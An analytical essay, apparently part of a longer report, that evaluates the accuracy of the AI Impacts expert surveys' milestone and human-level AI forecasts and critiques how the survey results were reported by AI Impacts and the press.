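The StarCraft milestone is harder to settle. DeepMind's AlphaStar outranked 99.8% of players in 2019, but DeepMind didn't show that it could beat the champions, and it didn't play from a video of the screen, which the milestone requires. Someone who takes "the best players" to mean professionals in general could still count it as a success.

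A task counts as feasible once a leading lab could do it within a year, so the Angry Birds forecast may have been right even though it looks like a failure. Perhaps no leading lab cared enough to try. Laundry is better evidence that a task became feasible later than forecast, because a robot that could fold clothes as fast as a shop worker would be worth a lot of money. In August 2025, more than three years after the forecast date, the robotics company Figure released a video of a humanoid robot folding laundry by itself, but the video doesn't establish that the robot could work that fast.

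One of the tasks AI Impacts added in 2023 was building a payment-processing website from scratch. The combined forecast gave AI at least an even chance of doing this by 2028, which now looks too cautious. Sarma and colleagues report that METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, estimated in December 2025 that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete half of tasks that take people nearly five hours. Later models have done better. METR didn't test this milestone, but building such a website is a similar kind of work.

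### How many tasks, and which ones

Alexander checked all 32 milestones in 2023 and at first found the 2016 forecasts astonishingly good. By his count, six milestones came earlier than the researchers expected and six came later, and only the Angry Birds milestone fell outside their 90% confidence range.

This verdict depends on which dates he used. He credits the researchers with predicting essays for 2023, "exactly right", but Grace and colleagues' combined forecast was 2026. He appears to have used the answers of people who named years, a format that produces earlier dates. Against the combined forecasts, at least eight of the milestones he counts as met came early, and two (poker and sorting long lists of numbers) came at about the right time. Four were overdue: Angry Birds, laundry, StarCraft, and beating novices at half of a set of Atari games after 20 minutes of practice. So the combined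 forecasts were mostly too late for language milestones and too early for games and robots.

A more formal assessment, *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 “Expert Survey on Progress in AI”*, shows the same weakness. With essays counted as met, the researchers' probabilities implied that about nine of the 32 milestones would be met by February 2023, which was close to the actual total of eleven. But their Brier score, the average squared difference between the probability given and what happened (1 or 0), was 0.24, and lower is better. Giving every milestone a 50% chance would have scored 0.25. Giving every milestone a 28% chance, which also implies about nine successes, would have scored about 0.23. The researchers were therefore no better at predicting which milestones would be met than a forecast that treated them all as equally likely.

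Alexander became much less impressed when he looked at the 2022 wave. All nine milestones that had been reached came earlier than its respondents expected, and they had given eight of the nine less than a 10% chance of happening so soon. The tasks they expected soonest were barely more likely than the others to be the ones AI mastered first, with a correlation of 0.1 to 0.2.

Machines had already reached some of these milestones when AI Impacts asked about them. It had kept the 2016 list intact, so in 2022 it asked when a machine would be able to win at poker. The median answer was 2027, eight years after Pluribus did. Some respondents, such as researchers who work on medical images, may never have heard of Pluribus. Others may have assumed that nobody would ask about a task machines could already do, and so took the question to mean something harder.

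That excuse is weaker for the five milestones that Alexander's judges credited to ChatGPT, which came out about three months after the survey closed. Respondents had put these milestones between four and ten years away. Given AI Impacts' definition of feasible, the right answer for anything ChatGPT could do was probably zero years, since a leading lab was evidently less than a year from doing it.

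The judges may have been generous, though. One milestone is to answer *any* easily searchable factual question better than an expert with internet access, but the first version of ChatGPT often made facts up. Another, which Alexander dates to 2021, is to write sorting code when "given only" a description of the goal and some examples. Graders disagreed about whether a language model qualifies if its training data included sorting programs. Stricter judges would date some of these milestones later, which would make the 2022 respondents' forecasts look more accurate.

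### Thirteen years in fourteen months

The change of venues explains little of the 13-year shift in the HLMI date between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, so researchers' opinions do seem to have changed.

Researchers had good reason to change their forecasts. Between the two surveys, ChatGPT and GPT-4 did things that many of them had expected to take years. Someone who learns that AI is progressing faster than she thought should expect later milestones sooner too, so it would have been strange if the answers had not changed.

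The size of the shift is harder to judge because the events were at very different distances to begin with. Forecasts for the 32 narrower tasks moved only one year earlier on average, with 21 moving earlier and 11 later, compared with 13 years for HLMI and 48 for FAOL. HLMI went from 37 years away to 24, and FAOL from 142 to 93, so both distances fell by about 35%. If a task was seven years away in 2022 and its date then moved one year earlier, it would have been just under five years away by the next survey, a fall of about 30%.

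Researchers seem to have shortened all their forecasts by roughly a third. They may have concluded that the whole field was speeding up, which would be reasonable. Or they may have changed their general impression of AI without asking which obstacles to HLMI or FAOL the new models had removed. The survey can't distinguish the two because it doesn't collect respondents' reasoning.

Alexander also worries about what he calls Platt's Law, after the writer Charles Platt, which is that people always predict human-level AI in about 30 years because that sounds neither naive nor defeatist. He found that between 2016 and 2022, the median forecast date for the narrower tasks moved three years later. That is halfway between no change, as if researchers had kept predicting the same date, and six years, as if they had kept predicting the same wait. The HLMI forecasts don't fit Platt's Law, since the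 predicted wait fell from 45 years to 37 and then to 24.

The instability matters to planners even if every revision was sensible. A ministry that adopted 2060 as its working date in 2022 would have had to replace it with 2047 a year later, and with 2042 after the 2024 wave. A realistic margin of error around the latest date should be at least as wide as those revisions. Both revisions also moved the date earlier. If people can confidently expect the next wave to do the same, the present date is already too late, but two large moves aren't enough to establish a pattern.

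### From milestones to HLMI and extinction

*Scoring forecasts* argues that the accuracy of the short-term forecasts is probably somewhat informative about the longer-term ones. That seems right for general tendencies. If researchers underestimated language models in both 2016 and 2022, they may still be underestimating them.

But HLMI requires machines to do every task, so its date depends on the task that takes longest to automate. If AI reached 31 of the 32 milestones five years ahead of the forecasts and the last one thirty years behind, the researchers would have been far too optimistic about HLMI, despite being too cautious about nearly every milestone. They have been poor at predicting which tasks will take longest, so even an excellent estimate of how many milestones AI will reach wouldn't show that their HLMI date is sound.

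Researchers also have better evidence about the near future. In 2016, someone who followed game-playing programs could see how strong the best poker programs were and how fast they were improving. Researchers can't yet study the system that will complete the last human task, and to forecast decades ahead they also have to allow for wars, laws and investment.

Extinction is even further removed, because it depends on what companies and governments do with AI as well as on what AI can do. Forecasts of it are also nearly impossible to score. Suppose one researcher gives extinction or disempowerment a 5% chance over the next century and another gives it 0.1%. If humanity is thriving in 2123, the first will have given that outcome a 95% chance and the second 99.9%, so it would barely show which of them was the better forecaster. Telling good forecasters of rare events from bad ones takes many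 such forecasts, and this question has only one outcome to check.

Poor results on the milestones are more informative than good ones. If researchers can't predict which games a computer will win within five years, there is little reason to trust their forecasts for the end of the century, but getting the games right would be only weak evidence that those longer forecasts are reliable.

### Why AI Impacts asks anyway

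AI Impacts agrees with much of this. In the *FAQ*, Grace calls experts' predictions "inconsistent and unreliable" and says readers should treat them as rough estimates. She gives two reasons for collecting them.

First, people have often assumed or claimed that nobody who works in AI worries about existential risk. If that were true, the public would have a strong reason to feel reassured. The survey shows that it's false, and Grace thinks this is a reason to investigate the risk seriously.

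The argument uses the survey as a record of opinion, so it doesn't require the forecasts to be accurate. About 1,000 respondents in 2023 gave an extremely bad long-run outcome at least a 10% chance, which is enough to refute a claim about "nobody" even if the sample is unrepresentative. A claim about most researchers, or about the median, does need a representative sample, as well as answers that roughly reflect what respondents think. Doubts about non-response and wording therefore matter much more to those claims than missed milestones do.

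Grace's second reason is that there is no alternative to guessing. A government that decides whether to speed up a technology or regulate it is already guessing how large the benefits and harms will be. She prefers trustworthy quantitative models where they exist, but otherwise she thinks the guesses of many fairly well-informed people are often better than the decision-maker's unstated guesses.

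When the survey is used as a forecast, its accuracy matters. The milestone record gives some support for using it to predict the overall pace of progress over a few years, but very little for using it to predict anything more specific. The comparison with an official's private hunch doesn't show that officials should rely on the survey, because they can also look at hardware trends, tests of current systems and the judgments of trained forecasters. Grace and colleagues recommend combining the survey with such evidence.

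Some decisions also need more accurate forecasts than others. Sarma and colleagues advise policymakers to use forecasts to choose which scenarios to prepare for, rather than plan around a single date. The 2023 respondents collectively gave a 10% chance of HLMI by 2027. An official could reasonably draw up a contingency plan based on that, even if she suspected the true figure was 3%. She would need far better evidence to decide that a pension system can ignore AI until 2047.

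Grace and Dietterich both favor further analysis. Grace writes that "urgent more dedicated analysis" is often a better response to the results than acting on the exact numbers, and Dietterich wants funding for careful assessment of each risk and benefit. They disagree about whether rough numbers are worth publishing in the meantime.

AI Impacts could make its second reason more convincing by scoring its own early forecasts. Respondents in 2016 expected 20 of the 32 milestones within ten years, and Alexander judged that nine of those 20 had arrived by 2023. The ten years are now over, so a panel of judges could agree on what each milestone means before looking at the forecasts, then grade the whole list. The panel could also check whether respondents who forecast the game and essay milestones well gave different dates for HLMI from the other respondents.

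## How has AI Impacts changed the way it reports the results?

AI Impacts has published more about its methods and their weaknesses over time, but often in places a hurried reader won't look. The table shows where each publication covers three facts that anyone quoting a result should know: how many people replied, how much the question format changes the dates, and how late the FAOL date is.

| Publication | Response rate | Effect of question format | FAOL |
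|---|---|---|---|
| Paper on the 2016 wave, 2017 | Not in the abstract | Not in the abstract | In the abstract |
| Blog post, August 2022 | Absent | Among the main findings | Left out, with a warning |
| Preprint, January 2024 | Around page 20 | Results section | In the abstract |
| Journal version, October 2025 | Sixteenth page | Results section | In the abstract |
| *FAQ*, October 2025 | Under its own heading | Listed as a weakness, without figures | Absent |
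| Home-page summary of the 2024 wave | Absent | Absent | Absent |

### The first paper and the 2022 post

In the abstract of their paper on the 2016 wave, Grace and her co-authors reported in one sentence that researchers gave an even chance of machines outperforming people at all tasks in 45 years and of automating all jobs in 120 years. Someone who read only the abstract could see the discrepancy.

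The 2022 results came out much faster. Grace posted them on 4 August, the day after the survey closed, with a link to lightly cleaned, anonymised data and an invitation to reanalyse it. She wrote that the shading on her cover chart was "probably" a confidence interval, because everyone who could confirm it had gone to bed. The post doesn't include the response rate, but AI Impacts reported it as 17% on its results page.

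Grace also wrote that the HLMI timeline had become about eight years shorter since 2016. The forecast wait had fallen from 45 years to 37, but six of those eight years had passed between the surveys, so the forecast date had moved only from 2061 to 2059. In the preprint, Grace and colleagues compare the dates instead. They recalculate the 2022 date as 2060 and report a shift of one year. In 2026, Portfolio went back to comparing waits and reported a fall of 27 years, from 45 to 18, though eight of those years are also due to the passage of time.

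In the *FAQ*, Grace calls the 2022 post "terse" and suggests that AI Impacts' thin description of its method may have led people to underrate it. In one online exchange that supports her suggestion, a reader who had objected to the low response rate hadn't known what AI Impacts did to reduce bias. After learning about this, the reader was more inclined to think the sample was representative.

### Two abstracts for the same survey

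Grace and colleagues rewrote much of the abstract between the preprint and the journal version, although both report the same 2023 answers.

| Subject | Preprint | Journal version |
|---|---|---|
| Size | "the largest survey of its kind" | Claim removed |
| When researchers answered | Not stated | October 2023 |
| Size of the 2022 wave | Not stated | 738 |
| Participation bias | Not mentioned | Steps taken against it, and "most groups responded at similar rates" |
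| Share giving at least 10% to outcomes as bad as extinction | 37.8% to 51.4% | 38% to 51%, "depending on how we asked" |
| Whether faster or slower progress would be better | Researchers disagreed | Sentence removed |

The words "depending on how we asked" are an improvement because without them, a reader could mistake the range for a margin of error, when it comes from four differently worded questions. But neither abstract mentions that the question format moves the HLMI date by 17 years.

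The new sentence about participation is less helpful. Industry researchers and highly cited authors were clearly less likely to reply than others, so "similar rates" overstates how evenly the groups responded. The sentence also doesn't address whether worried researchers were more likely to reply. "The response rate was 15%" would have been shorter and more informative.

Lilly, the Effective Altruism Forum commenter who had raised non-response bias, also complained that the preprint gave its response rate too late. Lilly thought it was on page 20, which is about right, and said that standard practice, at least in lilly's own field, was to give it up front, if not in the abstract. The journal version gives it on the sixteenth page, again in a section on limitations.

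Grace and colleagues expanded that section by adding the 2022 response rate and the completion rates for both waves, including 73% for 2022. They also reported how few respondents had thought extensively about smarter-than-human AI. Lilly had wanted the manuscript to include more of the forum discussion, but no source says that this led to the changes.

Other additions make the results look less dramatic. Grace and colleagues now report that, of the 18 tasks they compared with the 2016 wave, forecasts had moved later for 15 and earlier for three. By contrast, the preprint's abstract emphasises how much sooner researchers expected HLMI than in the survey a year before. The journal version also has a new section on other surveys, some of them more optimistic. In one, a 2023 survey of 216 computer science professors, 72% were optimistic about where AI will end up and 17% were pessimistic.

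AI Impacts also corrected a mistake. In the preprint, it wrote that all but four of the 39 tasks would probably be feasible within ten years, then listed six exceptions. The journal version gives the correct number, six.

Grace and colleagues left another mistake uncorrected. In both versions they write that up to 51% of respondents gave extinction or severe disempowerment a "greater than 10%" chance. The 51% is for the control question, which had a median answer of 10%, so at most half can have answered above 10%. They had counted everyone who answered 10% or more. Many people choose exactly 10%, so the difference isn't trivial.

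The journal version is also less informative in places. Its section on question formats no longer includes the admission that nobody knows which one is more accurate. Grace and colleagues also dropped two of the preprint's possible explanations for the gap between HLMI and FAOL: that respondents think of physical work only when asked about occupations, and that they confuse feasibility with adoption. Both explanations came from testing the questions, so a reader trying to explain the gap still needs the preprint.

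### Data, questions and code

With the preprint, Grace and colleagues pointed readers to the full questionnaire and their preregistered analysis plan. In the journal version, they give a single public address for the questions and anonymised answers. AI Impacts released open-source code with Adamczewski's reanalysis in December 2024. Its home page lists open code for the 2023 survey but not for the 2016 or 2022 surveys.

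Releasing the individual answers helps sceptics more than any rewording of the abstract could. Those who distrust the averaged curves can fit others, as Adamczewski did, and those who think a few answers of 50% inflate the extinction figures can count those answers. But the public data can't settle the argument about non-response, because it doesn't include the opinions of people who didn't answer.

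### How "respondents" became "researchers"

After the 2022 wave, people began repeating that half of AI researchers gave AI at least a 10% chance of causing human extinction. The figure comes from that wave's five-outcome question, where 48% of 559 respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an "extremely bad" outcome. The popular version omits the question's assumption that high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) will exist, treats "extremely bad" as meaning only extinction, and generalizes from 559 respondents to all AI researchers.

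Readers on internet forums corrected claims that applied the results to researchers in general. One pointed out that the finding was true only of respondents, who were 17% of those contacted. In another discussion, a writer who had written "48% of researchers" changed the sentence to begin "In a survey". He had assumed that readers would allow for selection bias without being told, but agreed that the wording should encourage them to.

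Some of the corrections were wrong too. One reader added that only 149 of the 738 respondents had given a probability for the "extremely bad" outcome, but those 149 had answered the general question about extinction or disempowerment, which isn't where the 48% comes from.

Grace wrote "respondents" in her 2022 post, so the word was dropped later. But AI Impacts sometimes generalises too. In the journal version, Grace and colleagues say their results suggest that concern about existential risk is "widely held within the AI research community". That may well be true, but the inference assumes that non-respondents are fairly similar to respondents.

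Coverage of the 2023 results dropped other qualifiers. Gizmodo's *Researchers Say There’s a 5% Chance That AI Will Cause Human Extinction* opens by saying that "the leading AI scientists" see a 5% chance that AI will become uncontrollable and wipe out humanity. Half of the respondents had worked in their area for five years or less, so many were hardly leading scientists. Only one question mentioned people's inability to control AI, and its median answer was 10%. The 5% came from other questions, and those that asked directly about extinction also covered disempowerment. Gizmodo did quote Grace and colleagues' warning that experts' predictions aren't a reliable guide to objective truth.

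In October 2025, PYMNTS's *AI Experts Predict Human-Level Intelligence Could Arrive by 2047* said the survey had been released "this month". The journal article had, but the answers were two years old by then. The PYMNTS article also called the survey the largest to date. Grace and colleagues had removed that claim from the abstract but kept it in the introduction, although AI Impacts reported in the *FAQ* the same month that the survey by O'Donovan and colleagues was 53% larger.

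Specialists make such mistakes too. Sarma and colleagues define HLMI as machines that can do most human professions at least as well as a typical person, which resembles Müller and Bostrom's older definition, not the one AI Impacts used. They present the 69-year gap between HLMI and FAOL as a framing effect. But under their definition, much of the gap would be a real difference, because doing most jobs adequately is much easier than doing all of them better and more cheaply.

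Putting the response rate in the abstract would probably bring it to more readers, though many writers would still leave it out. Writers sometimes copy from abstracts, and Time described the 2023 wave in the preprint's own words as "the largest of its kind". But that abstract also gave the FAOL date, and six of the seven articles in which Adamczewski found either date gave only the HLMI date.

Two articles about the 2024 wave were more careful. Portfolio gave the number of invitations and the response rate in a note on the method, and warned that the extinction question also covers lasting disempowerment. SMARTmania also mentioned disempowerment and reported that about a tenth of those contacted replied.

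### The FAQ as a document

Grace published the *FAQ* on 31 October 2025 to keep old misconceptions from confusing how people interpret the 2024 results. She covers "the main concerns I know about" and asks readers to send her any she has missed. She doesn't name the critics she is answering. All twelve headings are questions, such as "Is the survey small?", and six of her answers begin with "No".

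The flat denials are most convincing on matters of fact. For instance, Grace reports that on average 96% of the people who saw an ordinary question answered it. Even the most skipped question, about when machines could take over the work of AI researchers, was answered by 90%. Critics who inferred that many people had refused to answer had misunderstood the random assignment of questions.

Grace says that criticisms of the method "mostly" result from such basic misunderstandings. That fits the claim about skipped questions, but not lilly's worry about who opens the survey or Tim van Erven's complaint that respondents have to guess which catastrophe they are estimating. Both objections would stand even if the critic understood the design perfectly. Grace takes the possibility of non-response bias seriously and argues at length that its effect is small, so she is more respectful when she answers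 the critics than when she describes them in general.

Near the end she concedes the survey's main weaknesses, but introduces them by saying that they "don't affect our results about expert concern about risk of extinction or similar". This is hard to accept, because one weakness she lists, uncertainty about which catastrophes respondents have in mind, directly concerns those results, and another, non-response bias, could change the share of researchers who seem concerned. She could fairly have said that she considers the effects too small to overturn the finding that many researchers take the risk seriously.

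Grace writes in the *FAQ* that AI Impacts highlights respondents' sensitivity to wording when it reports results. This is true of the survey's largest inconsistency, the gap of 56 to 104 years between HLMI and FAOL, which the *FAQ* doesn't mention but the abstract of every paper up to 2025 does. It is less true of the effect of question format, which has been prominent only in the 2022 post.

She also discusses the 2023 wave throughout, even where critics had the 2022 wave in mind. When she defends the survey's size, though, she notes that people may have been complaining about the earlier sample.

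### Twenty-one months for the 2024 results

AI Impacts collected its most recent answers in December 2024 and published them in September 2026. It had released the first 2022 results in a day and the 2023 preprint in about ten weeks.

In July 2025, AlexChalk asked for newer surveys in *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?* (2025) because some of the existing ones were a few years old. Grace replied two days later that the 2024 results should be out soon. Three months after that, the *FAQ* still listed them as "coming soon!", and a reader later quoted the phrase in a comment and added "bump". The results came out more than a year after Grace's reply. No source explains the delay, though removing the people AI Impacts had invited by mistake must have taken some time.

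Portfolio notes the age of the data but says it doesn't make the results less significant. That seems too generous for the forecast dates, because the HLMI date moved by 13 years between two surveys only 14 months apart. A forecast that was 21 months old at publication may therefore be a poor guide to what researchers thought by then. The respondents also answered almost a year before DeepSeek reported its result on the Putnam competition. The delay probably matters less for the extinction results, because the median for an extremely bad outcome stayed at 5% from 2016 to 2023.

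Grace argues for publishing quickly in the *FAQ*. Asked whether the research is too poor for an academic journal, she answers that the near-identical 2016 survey passed peer review, that publication is costly and slow, and that survey results are "much more interesting sooner than later". This is a good defence of the 2022 post and the 2023 preprint, but it also shows why the loss of early results from the 2024 wave matters to readers.

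The full title of the 2026 report is *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers: uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought*. It states conclusions, whereas earlier titles named the subject or asked a question. "Sooner" is fair, since the HLMI and FAOL dates both moved earlier. AI Impacts was also right to put 1,580 in the title instead of the 2,052 people who replied, because the results come from the smaller group.

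On its home page, AI Impacts calls the 2024 wave "the largest survey of AI researchers conducted at the time", just above an entry giving 2,778 respondents for 2023. The claim is wrong by every available count. The 2024 wave had fewer respondents than the 2023 wave, even before the exclusions, and AI Impacts sent slightly fewer invitations. Most likely, someone reused a description of the 2023 wave, which AI Impacts calls the largest "at the time" in the *FAQ*.
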